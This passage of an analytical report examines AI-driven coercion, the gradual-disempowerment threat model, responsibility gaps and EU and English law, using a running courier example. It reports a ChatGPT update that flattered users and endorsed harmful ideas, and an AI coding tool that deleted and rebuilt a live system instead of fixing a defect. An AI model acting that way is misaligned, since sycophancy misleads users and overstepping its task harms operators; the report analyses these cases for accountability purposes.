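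In Lange's view, the wrong lies in designing a product to make people expect commitment and care when its structure cannot support those expectations. The company's power over the product is not enough to make this wrong, since a novelist has just as much control over a character whom readers love. Nor does the wrong require malice or a harmful update, because a company that never changed its companions would still be maintaining the gap between what users expect and what the product can support. Lange also distinguishes this wrong from domination. A provider with the same power over a product that did not invite such expectations might dominate its users, but it would not commit this wrong.

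Users have some influence from outside. They can cancel, complain publicly or move to a competitor, and, as Lange accepts, one who runs a companion on her own computer avoids the problem altogether. It is also unclear whether providers should have less power to revise their systems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering. It praised people uncritically and endorsed harmful ideas, and within days the company used the same power to withdraw the update. Lange proposes independent review, notice periods and a chance to opt out before a companion's personality changes. These measures would have helped Replika's users, but a notice period could also have delayed the withdrawal of the ChatGPT update, so any such rule would need an exception for urgent repairs.

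Nobody coerced Replika's users when Luka changed their companions, because Luka was not trying to get them to do anything. But their attachment would give a company an effective way to coerce them. Suppose it told a user that her companion would forget her unless she paid twice as much. If the companion is an ordinary product, this is a price rise. If Lange is right that the company took on an obligation to her by encouraging her to rely on the companion, it is threatening to withhold something it owes her, and the demand could meet the first part of Wertheimer's test. Meeting the second part would depend on whether she could reasonably accept losing the companion.

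### When institutions stop needing people

The largest version of the worry concerns people who may never talk to a chatbot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. The argument can be set out in five steps:

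1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to take part in them, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will increasingly be able to do what people do in those roles.
3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people with AI, and those that hold back lose ground.
4. Institutions will therefore need people less and less, and will have less reason to serve them.
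5. Voting and consumer choice will not make up for this, because they weaken too as people's economic and cultural influence declines.

The first premise is easy to miss because people usually notice this kind of power only when they threaten to use it. Suppose one of the courier's firms takes 90,000 a week in delivery fees. If all its couriers went on strike, it would lose all of it, so it has reason to listen to them even when nobody mentions a strike. If robots took over nine in ten deliveries, a strike by the remaining couriers would cost the firm 9,000 a week. Nobody would have threatened the couriers or broken a promise to them, and each would still need 400 a week.

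Because of the third premise, no one has to intend the result. A manager might prefer to keep the couriers but buy the robots anyway because his competitors have them. This is similar to Roberts's view that market forces dominate producers. Under the fifth premise, the losses can reinforce one another. People with less money have less influence over what the media produce and what politicians hear, and a government that no longer depends on their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes.

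None of this requires the kind of disempowerment found in the Claude conversations. A courier could understand exactly what was happening, judge it by her own values and still be unable to affect it. But Sharma and colleagues suggest how that kind could lead to this one. Before people have to compete with AI systems working alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those people let their assistants make choices that do not reflect their values, and win because they are faster, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody quite holds.

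### Would people let it happen?

Some critics doubt that there is much power to lose. *Gradual Empowerment?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. It adds that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. On this view, AI systems could disempower everyone only if a critical mass of them colluded, and those in China and America are unlikely to collude. Cheap copies of leading models also suggest that many people will own AI.

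The point about collusion does not seem to address the argument, because the five steps do not include an agreement among AI systems. Organisations can each stop needing people without consulting one another, just as the firms in version 4 each adopted a ranking rule. Competition protects an individual partly because somebody usually wants her work or her custom, so the absence of collusion does not help her if nobody wants her work.

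The point about ownership is stronger. If most people own a share of the machines, they keep an income and remain customers whom firms want to please. But their shares are only as secure as the state's willingness to enforce them, as Hale would say of any property. Step 4 gives a reason to worry about that willingness. Still, states protect many owners who do no work, so this worry is far from a prediction.

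*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a properly aligned AI, one that pursued the aims we want it to, might steer events better and so give us more effective control. The post also suggests that we could deal with problems as they emerge. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

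Much depends on whose aims the AI pursues. If every firm has an AI that faithfully does what the firm wants, the third premise still holds because the firms are still competing. An AI that looked after humanity as a whole might well prevent gradual disempowerment, but that is a much more ambitious kind of alignment. Dealing with problems as they emerge is sensible as long as people keep the means to do it. Governments have acted slowly on climate change despite decades of clear scientific warnings, even though they still need their citizens.

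Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that these scenarios treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

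Psychology's reactance theory gives another reason to expect resistance, because it holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom they value become motivated to get it back. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. For example, the European Union's stronger social protection might absorb the loss of jobs, while the Chinese state could restrict how firms deploy AI. People may even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the response to anticipated AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development.

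Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but as Jedlička notes, they assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI could contain it. Jedlička also admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A further problem with Jedlička's historical cases is that most successful resistance depended on the resisters being needed. A strike at the firm with robots costs it a tenth of what it once did, and a government that can police a city with machines need not worry whether its soldiers would fire on the crowd.

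Resistance is most likely to succeed while institutions still depend on people, but that is also when the losses are smallest and easiest to tolerate. People could overcome this problem if enough of them acted on a forecast. Jedlička shows convincingly that a smooth, worldwide slide is unlikely, but concedes that events could still follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupts, and that some paths may end in disempowerment anyway. The criticism therefore weakens the prediction more than it weakens the mechanism. If people stop being needed and find no other source of influence, it is still hard to see what would make institutions serve them.

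If Jedlička is right about conflict, disempowerment that began without pressure would later involve it. For example, a government that sends armed drones to break up a protest is clearly coercing the protesters.

### When lost alternatives become coercion

The courier's case shows that disempowerment and coercion don't always change together, and that one can rise while the other falls. Suppose her firms buy robots, which take over the late shifts first and then nearly all the others. Her best other job still pays 350, and later the city council tops up low incomes by 100 a week. The table shows what she has if she does nothing that others are pressing her to do.

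| Stage | Weekly income if she refuses | What someone wants from her |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking rule is in force | 380 | Late shifts |
| Robots do the late shifts | 540 | Nothing |
| Robots do nearly all the shifts | 350 | Nothing |
| The council pays 100 to people who let an app track them | 350 | To accept tracking |
| The council pays 100 to everyone on a low income | 450 | Nothing |

When robots take the late shifts, the pressure on her disappears because the firms no longer need her to work evenings. She also starts to lose what bargaining power she had. By the third stage she can't cover her rent and food, which is worse than anything the ranking rule did to her. But no one is getting her to do or forgo anything in particular. She is disempowered and poor, but nobody and nothing is coercing her, unless the need to earn a living can coerce people by itself.

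The fourth stage is different because something she needs now depends on her doing what someone else wants. With tracking she has 450, and without it she has 350. If she accepts for that reason, she does so non-voluntarily by Olsaretti's definition. Whether the council coerces her is disputed, as it is for the volunteers in clinical trials, because the payment leaves her better off than she would otherwise be. On Wertheimer's test, the answer depends on whether the council owes her the money unconditionally. On McGregor's account, the council coerces her if it decides to take advantage of her dependence. At the second stage, when she had 540, she could easily have refused the same proposal.

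Losing alternatives therefore seems to become coercion when both her remaining options are no longer acceptable and some person, rule or process makes relief depend on her doing something in particular. The robots leave her without acceptable options, but they don't make relief depend on what she does. A formal measure of lost power, which tracks how much a person can still achieve, could reflect the fall from 540 to 350 without showing whether anyone had begun to exploit it.

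The condition can arise without anyone choosing it. Consider a translator who needs 400 a week, charges 10 a page and translates 60 pages a week by hand, for 600. An AI assistant would let her produce 180 pages, but she finds its phrasing dull and prefers her own. While the price stays at 10, she earns enough working by hand. Then so many other translators start using assistants that the price falls to 4. She now earns 240 a week by hand, which is less than she needs, but would earn 720 with the assistant.

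At the old price, a translator who let the assistant choose her words could have stopped whenever she liked, like most of the users in the Claude study. At the new price she has to use it, although no client has told her to and the other translators are only trying to earn a living. On an intent-based account, she is unlucky but not coerced. On a structural account that accepts coercion without a coercer, her case is a better example than the four delivery firms, because no single translator or client could restore her old choice by acting differently.

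The last row of the table shows that coercion can be a misleading measure of how much power people have lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy is meeting those needs, which an unconditional payment of 450 a week would do for the courier. She could then refuse the tracking, the late shifts and almost any other demand. She would be harder to coerce than at any time since the firms adopted the ranking rule, except while she was earning 540. But she would depend on the council for the payment, and if the council no longer needed her work, her taxes or her vote, she would have no way to make it keep paying.

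## Who is responsible when no one intended the harm?

A courier who finds out that a ranking rule costs people like her 160 a week may want an apology, compensation and a new rule. These correspond to three kinds of responsibility, which different people may bear: blame for the harm, a duty to repair it, and a duty to change what caused it. If a girl kicks a football through a neighbour's window, her father may not be to blame, but he should probably pay for the glass, and perhaps only the council can fence off the playground.

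The lack of intent bears only on blame, and does not rule it out, because people can also be to blame for recklessness or negligence. Cases are harder when nobody seems to have been even negligent, or when so many people contributed to the harm that it is unclear who was negligent.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for a harm. One cause is the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a system that the person closest to an accident is often not the one who made the decision behind it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describe four levels at which the problem arises:

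- No one in a company makes all the decisions about a system.
- Separate teams write its parts, often using code from outside the company.
- The system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable.
- The fault may lie in the hardware, or where the hardware meets the code.

Suppose the courier's rank falls because the app recorded a late delivery. The firm's staffing team set the target, an outside developer wrote the ranking software, a map service underestimated the ride time, and her phone lost its signal outside the restaurant. The team, the developer and the map service can each blame the others or the lost signal.

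Machine learning involves more people, who decide what a model should predict, pick the data, choose among trained versions and monitor the one they deploy. Many firms also build on models that another company trained, and many people worked on those models too. Machine learning also gives developers a new excuse. If they expect a skin-cancer detector to be right 94% of the time, they can describe any mistake as one of the expected 6%, even one that better data would have prevented.

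Someone may be to blame for a harm even when we don't know who. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was. Cooper and colleagues likewise think that tracing a harm through a machine-learning system is a technical problem that people can solve.

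### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, we hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. If the machine learns, Matthias argued, they cannot in principle predict its behaviour, so we cannot hold them responsible for it. Society would have to stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that for some of what they do, even a thorough investigation would find no one responsible.

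Version 3 of the courier's case looks like an example. Nobody at the firm chose the penalty or knew about it, and it makes little sense to blame the optimiser that found it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome she could not predict. On its account, she is responsible if she helped to cause the outcome, could weigh up her options and decide, and knew or should have known what might follow. She need not have been in control when it happened. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist could not steer at that moment, but he knew the risk when he got into the car. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot tell whom it will kill, but he knows that it may kill civilians.

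How specific must a firm's foresight be for it to be responsible? The firm in version 3 could not have predicted this particular penalty. But it gave an optimiser control over couriers' shifts and rewarded it only for punctuality, so it could have foreseen that the optimiser might find some way to pressure them. Still, blaming a firm for every harm it could vaguely imagine would be too harsh.

A fairer question is whether the firm took reasonable precautions, such as checking what happened to couriers who turned down work. If it did check and still could not have found the penalty, there might be a real gap in responsibility, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts can happen when the consequences were unforeseeable. As cases accumulate, it becomes harder for firms to claim that they could not have foreseen such penalties. After the Bologna judgment on Deliveroo in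 2020, delivery firms had a public warning about what ranking systems can do.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that responsibility gaps cannot exist. A gap would require that blame is fitting and that nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. The argument is valid, but some harms may still *seem* to call for blame when nobody deserves it.

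Their explanation of why people see responsibility gaps is more useful. Sometimes the harm was only an accident. In other cases people overlook indirect blame, which falls on those who designed, approved or regulated a system rather than on its operator. If a machine injures a factory worker whose colleagues couldn't have known it lacked a safety device, the safety officers who failed to install the device may still be to blame.

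Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also warn against measuring blame by what a human would have deserved for the same act. A dispatcher who secretly demoted couriers for declining late shifts would deserve considerable blame. If an optimiser does this, it does not mean that someone must deserve the same amount. Similarly, when a toddler breaks a vase, no one need deserve the blame an adult would have deserved for breaking it.

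They prefer to ask about "control gaps", in which a system has less control over its effects than it should, and so exposes people to unacceptable risks. The people who build, deploy and regulate the system have a duty to close such gaps. In version 3, the firm could do this by limiting how far the optimiser may lower anyone's rank. The duty applies even before any courier has lost a shift, when there is nothing yet to blame anyone for.

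### Too many people who should answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and drove on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. For Kiener, someone is answerable in this way if they caused a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they met that obligation in full.

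When an AI system causes harm that no one intended, engineers, testers, users and regulators may all be responsible at once. Adding more people does not reduce what each must answer for, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among them.

Suppose that in version 4 a courier declines late work under all four firms' rules, falls 20 short of her rent and food every week, and eventually loses her flat. Each firm took 40 of the lost pay, but each partly caused the whole eviction. The same is true when sixteen firms take 10 each, although removing any one of those penalties would still leave her short. Kiener notes that theories of causation disagree about how such facts affect the *degree* of someone's responsibility, but he thinks that even a tiny contributor has to answer for the harm.

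The firms could object that they had no obligation to guard against the effects of one another's rules. This objection is more plausible from the first firm to adopt a rule than from the fourth, if it knew about the other three. Sixteen letters that read "we took reasonable care" would not help the courier much, so answerability needs to come with repair or reform.

### Does AI undermine blame itself?

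In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that AI agents undermine the assumptions behind the usual way of finding fault. To establish fault, we identify an actor, a duty, and a breach that led to the injury. This works when the actors are human, they decide one after another, and we can trace cause and effect. AI agents can act before anyone has time to intervene, and their actions result from training data, objectives and live inputs that no one person controls.

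One example is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers had assigned Kiro, an AI coding tool, to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. Kiro instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

But Medsker and Virmani themselves trace the outage to human decisions about what the tool was allowed to do, and to a rule requiring two people's approval that nobody had extended to AI agents. The tool acted too fast for anyone to stop it, which makes those earlier decisions more important. Their argument therefore supports looking for fault in those decisions more than it supports concluding that no one can be blamed.

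In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They mean that these systems have power over what happens to people, without claiming that the systems are persons or conscious. They say that, in private law, companies may deploy AI on a large scale without it being clear who is responsible when the AI in effect makes the decisions.

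Treating the optimiser in version 3 as an actor is useful for reform because it draws attention to the optimiser's power over rankings, but it is less useful for blame and repair. The optimiser has no money to compensate anyone, and blaming it would be what Nissenbaum called using the computer as a scapegoat. Medsker and Virmani recount a similar attempt by Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

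### When the company is at fault

A company is a better candidate for responsibility than its software, and it can be at fault even when its employees mostly are not. Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how an organisation can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to keep the ranking rule in version 2. They agree to keep it only if the answer to all three questions below is yes, and they vote on each question separately.

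| | Does it fill the late shifts? | Can couriers afford the penalty? | Do their contracts allow it? | Director's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | Drop the rule |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | Drop the rule |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | Drop the rule |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question gets a majority of yes votes, so the firm keeps the rule, although every director thinks it should be dropped and can truthfully tell the courier so. The decision comes from the firm's procedure. List and Pettit conclude that we should hold the firm itself responsible, because otherwise no one will be held responsible for some wrongs.

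Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to concluding that a company can fairly be blamed just because nobody else can. If a company could respond only to its own interests and never to moral reasons, we would have to exempt it from blame, as we exempt a small child. The firm in the example passes this test fairly easily, since it asked whether couriers could afford the penalty, and it could have acted on a different answer.

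Blaming the firm also does not clear everyone in it. Somebody chose to count the votes question by question, and any director could have pointed out that they all opposed the result. Pettit worries that if we never blamed organisations themselves, people could set them up to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who did this on purpose would be indirectly to blame for what followed.

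### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young thought that blame was the wrong place to start with many injustices. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to get to work, then finds another flat but cannot pay the landlord's deposit of three months' rent. She may become homeless, although everyone she has dealt with has acted lawfully and some have been kind.

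Young sees a social structure as the result of many people and institutions acting in ways that open options for some people and close them for others. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) extends her ideas to automated systems, including those that manage delivery drivers who cannot see or control how the systems work.

Young contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility to the person whose wrongful act caused a harm, and Young keeps it for cases with an identifiable wrongdoer. Under the "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust structure through their ordinary actions shares a responsibility to change it, which they can fulfill only by acting with others. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and having it does not imply that they have done anything wrong.

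People do not all have to do the same amount. Young gives four considerations, which are easy to apply to version 4:

- **Power.** Each firm can repeal its own rule, and a regulator can bind all four. A single customer can do very little.
- **Privilege.** The firms gain from the filled shifts, and customers get hot meals at ten o'clock.
- **Interest.** Couriers have the most to gain from change, so they share the responsibility too, although they are the victims.
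- **Collective ability.** A couriers' union or a trade association can act sooner than people who would first have to organise.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that this excuses people for past failures to act. Suppose the four firms learn in January that their rules together leave couriers unable to refuse late work. The firms have a responsibility to do something about it, but by June they have done nothing. If responsibility concerns only the future, they still have to act in June but aren't at fault for having done nothing so far, and the same will be true next January. Nussbaum thinks that people who fail to carry out a duty are at fault.

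Young answers that we can criticise people for doing too little without blaming them for the injustice. That seems right for the customer, because she was not obliged to do any particular thing by June. It is much less convincing for a firm that knew repealing its rule would bring a courier from 380 back up to 420 and did not even consider doing so. Calling our response to that firm "criticism" hardly makes it different from blame.

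The political theorist Maeve McKeown has a better reply. She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice: those no one can fix, those powerful agents could fix but do not, and those powerful agents deliberately maintain. Blame is appropriate for the second and third. By this test, the four firms are more open to blame than the sixteen, since any one of the four could give the courier an acceptable alternative. So Nussbaum's objection succeeds against the firms, but it does not require us to blame everyone who has ordered a meal.

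### Dividing responsibility for the courier's case

In this example, as before, the courier needs 400 a week, and her contracts promise that she may decline any shift without penalty. An outside developer sells the firm its ranking software. The first table shows who is responsible for what if responsibility depends on intent.

| | 1. Manager fills shifts | 2. Firm keeps the rule | 3. Optimiser finds the rule | 4. Four firms |
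|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Blame, repair, reform | Blame, repair, reform | Blame if careless; repair, reform | Each: blame, repair and reform for its own 40 |
| Managers | Blame for the rule's author | Blame for those who knew | Blame for anyone who should have checked | Blame for each rule's author |
| Developer | None | None | Blame and some repair if it hid a known risk | None |
| Customers | None | None | None | None |
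| Regulator | Reform: enforce the promise | Reform: enforce the promise | Reform: enforce the promise | Reform: enforce each promise |

An intent-based account of *coercion* is compatible with blaming people for harm they did not intend. On this account, the firm in version 3 did not coerce anyone, but it may have been negligent. It also broke its promise, so it owes couriers repair even if it took every reasonable precaution. The regulator would deserve blame only if it had ignored clear warnings.

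Compensation for lost earnings would leave out the couriers whom the rule successfully pressured. A courier who declined late shifts for ten weeks lost 1,600 through the penalty, which the firm can pay back. A courier who gave in and worked late lost no pay and so would receive nothing. To make amends to those who gave in, the firm would have to put a monetary value on their lost evenings, or at least apologise and let them choose their shifts first for a while.

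A structural account can accept everything in the first table, because it does not deny that people do wrong. It adds the duties below.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Give couriers a secure right to decline | Change the optimiser's goal and cap its penalties | Repeal its rule or seek a common one; help repair the combined harm |
| Managers | Report what the rule does to couriers | Look for penalties nobody chose | Find out what rival firms' rules add |
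| Developer | Make penalties visible | Test for hidden penalties before selling | Warn buyers about combined effects |
| Customers | Accept dearer or slower late meals | Accept dearer or slower late meals | Support a rule for all four firms |
| Regulator | Protect the right to decline | Require checks on rankings | Bind all four firms at once |

Medsker and Virmani divide duties similarly. Developers should limit what their systems can do and document it honestly, while firms that deploy those systems should give people real authority to override them. Someone also needs to have the job of answering for the system's effects. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that some writers hold military commanders responsible for autonomous weapons, but that other uses of AI have nobody in a comparable role. A delivery firm could create one by naming a manager who must answer for the rankings'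 effects.

Customers bear a small share of the responsibility. Suppose couriers would happily work late for 45 a shift instead of 30, and deliver ten meals in that time. Filling the shifts without any penalty would then add 1.50 to the cost of each meal. A customer who can afford this has no good reason to object to it, but tipping 1.50 would not bring it about, because the ranking rule would stay the same. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* similarly criticizes measuring AI's energy use per query, which turns a question for companies and regulators into one about users' personal virtue.

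The intent-based and structural accounts agree most closely about versions 1 and 2, where the structural account mainly calls for broader reform. They disagree most about version 4, especially if there is no contractual promise. Each firm could then rank couriers as it liked, and on the intent-based account, perhaps nobody would owe the courier anything. On the structural account, the firms and the regulator would still have to change the arrangement, whether or not anyone had done wrong.

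### Shielding the powerful, or leaving the system in place

Critics of structural explanations suspect that these explanations let powerful people avoid responsibility, and sometimes they do. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone obscures their own responsibility by handing an action to a technology, so that people don't ask them to answer for the results. The manager in version 1 would be doing this if he told the courier that "the system" had lowered her rank. A firm in version 2 could do it more subtly by commissioning a report on the pressures of the late-evening market.

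However, both would be misusing the structural account. It assigns greater duties to those with more power, so the firm has greater duties than anyone except the regulator, and the account gives it no reason to withhold its records. The danger of misuse is greater if people accept Young's forward-looking duties but forget that she also kept the liability model. The officials who hid legal advice about Robodebt would have had much to gain from an inquiry concerned only with the future.

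The opposite charge is that people who look for culprits stop once they find one. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage is an example. Even if the engineer's permissions were too broad, blaming the engineer does not explain why a coding tool could delete a live system without anyone's approval. Medsker and Virmani use M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Requiring a human to approve each decision can put that person in this position if they have neither the information nor the time to refuse.

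The courier would gain nothing if the firm in version 3 dismissed the manager who failed to check but kept the optimiser's goal, or if an investigator in version 4 blamed each rule's author but left the rules in force.

Neither charge is a reason to give up blame or reform, but the two can conflict. Young worried that blame makes people defensive, and a firm that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to examine its optimiser, while a firm that expects no blame has little reason to hurry. Treating a firm leniently for a penalty that it looks for, reports and repairs, and much more severely for one that it finds and keeps, could reduce this conflict. Once the firm in version 3 knows about the penalty, it is in the same position as the firm in version 2 for each week that it keeps it.

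## Does the law look for intention or for effect?

A courier who wanted to sue over the ranking rule would find no general law against coercion. Contract, criminal, consumer and employment law each have their own tests for pressure, and they differ in what she would have to prove about the firm's state of mind. Some claims would require her to prove a deliberate threat, while others would require her to show only what the firm's software did to her.

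### Contracts made under duress

Duress is the closest contract law comes to the philosophers' idea of coercion. Under the US *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, someone can cancel a contract if she agreed to it because of an improper threat that "leaves the victim no reasonable alternative". English courts similarly ask whether illegitimate pressure caused her to agree and whether she had a reasonable alternative. The other party need not have wanted to harm her, but there has to be a threat or something like one, so duress is hard to commit by accident.

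A threat to break a contract can be illegitimate, which helps the courier if her contract lets her decline any shift without a penalty. Without that term, she would have to argue that a *lawful* threat was duress, and English courts rarely accept this. In *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021), a small travel agency depended on selling tickets for the only airline that flew directly between Britain and Pakistan. The airline cut the agency's ticket allocation, gave notice to end its contract, and offered a new one only if the agency gave up its claims to unpaid commission. The agency signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

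The Supreme Court refused to set the agreement aside. The airline genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission, and the judges held that driving a hard bargain from a monopoly position was not duress. Lord Burrows would have accepted a claim of duress if the airline had made its demand in bad faith, but the majority required more than bad faith. The agency's options would have been the same whether the airline acted in good or bad faith, so the legal test here depends on the coercer's reasons, as some philosophers' accounts of coercion do.

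### "Knows or ought to know"

English criminal law is less demanding about the state of mind of someone who abuses a partner. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence in England and Wales to engage repeatedly or continuously in "controlling or coercive" behaviour towards a partner, former partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, who must either fear violence on at least two occasions or suffer serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her daily life. The maximum sentence is five years.

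The offender need not intend this effect. It is enough that he "knows or ought to know" that his behaviour will have it, and he ought to know whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. The violent husband in Garnett's example, who never notices what his rages do to his wife, could therefore be guilty.

Purpose may still matter in deciding whether behaviour is "controlling". Section 76 does not define the word, but the Home Office's 2015 guidance described controlling behaviour as acts "designed to make a person subordinate" or dependent. A husband who believed he was acting in his wife's best interests also has a defence if his behaviour was reasonable, unless it made her fear violence.

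The offence does not cover employers, but a similar standard for them would clearly apply to version 2 of the courier's case, in which the firm knows what its rule does. In version 3, nobody has noticed the optimiser's penalty, although the firm's records show that couriers who decline late shifts fall in the rankings. The result would depend on whether unread records count as information the firm has. If they do, the firm ought to have known about the penalty, but if they do not, a firm could protect itself by checking its records as little as possible.

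### Pressure on consumers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans "aggressive" selling. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and so leads him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop without proof of intention or even negligence, although the definition of undue influence seems to require purpose: it means exploiting a position of power over the consumer "so as to apply pressure".

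This does not make every kind of pressure unlawful. In a case about the telecoms company Orange Polska, customers who had ordered by phone or online had to sign the contract while the delivery courier waited. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned the customer that delaying the signature would mean worse terms.

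The directive could apply to the company that tells an attached user its AI companion will forget her unless she pays twice as much. A regulator could order the company to stop even if software had written the message and nobody at the company had read it. The delivery courier cannot use the directive against her firm, because it protects people as consumers, not as workers.

### What the AI Act bans

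Article 5(1)(a) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to workers and consumers alike. As adopted in 2024, it bans selling or using an AI system if five conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
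3. They do this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
4. She therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition clearly does not require an intention to distort behaviour, but the word "purposefully" in the first seems to require one. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word broadly enough to include systems that have learned to manipulate people from their training data or from human feedback, even though no one intended it. According to the Act's preamble, the provider also need not have intended the harm.

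The third condition excludes most coercion. A courier who has read the ranking rule makes a well-informed decision to give in to it, as does someone who hands her wallet to a robber. The hidden penalty in version 3 puts pressure on couriers only once they have worked it out, and by then they are better informed, so the ban fits that version no better. The ban therefore targets manipulation and applies to coercion only when the two occur together, for example when a chatbot invents a penalty to frighten someone into buying insurance.

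The next paragraph, Article 5(1)(b), is closer to coercion. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", again with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The system doesn't have to use a hidden technique. A courier who needs every shift to pay her rent might try to rely on this ban, but the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation, so an ordinary tight budget may not be enough.

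Both bans apply only to AI systems, which generally do not include software that only follows rules written by people. The manager's handwritten rule in version 1 and Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 would therefore probably fall outside the Act. The bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify how its rules are implemented.

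### Who, or what, made the decision?

European data protection law instead regulates how a company makes decisions. With some exceptions, a company may not let an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*).

The Dutch regulator fined Uber after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. This happened between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

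The regulator did not have to show that Uber meant to frighten its drivers, or that they had taken unwanted trips out of fear. But the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a regulator can fine a company only if the company broke data protection law at least negligently. Its managers need not have known about the breach, so a firm could not avoid a fine simply by showing that its directors had never heard of the penalty in version 3.

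### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, has the rule that best fits the courier's complaint. The rule bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making "in a manner that puts undue pressure on platform workers", and it does not mention intention. The wording quoted here is from EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work.

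In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe the kind of pressure the rule might cover. In research across a dozen countries, drivers reported accepting rides they thought unsafe because declining could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Whether such pressure is *undue* depends on what platforms may fairly ask of drivers, so the directive needs a moral baseline, much as Wertheimer's test does.

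The directive also gives workers several rights:

- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor them and judge their performance.
- Only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.
- Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions and contest them.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they change these systems.
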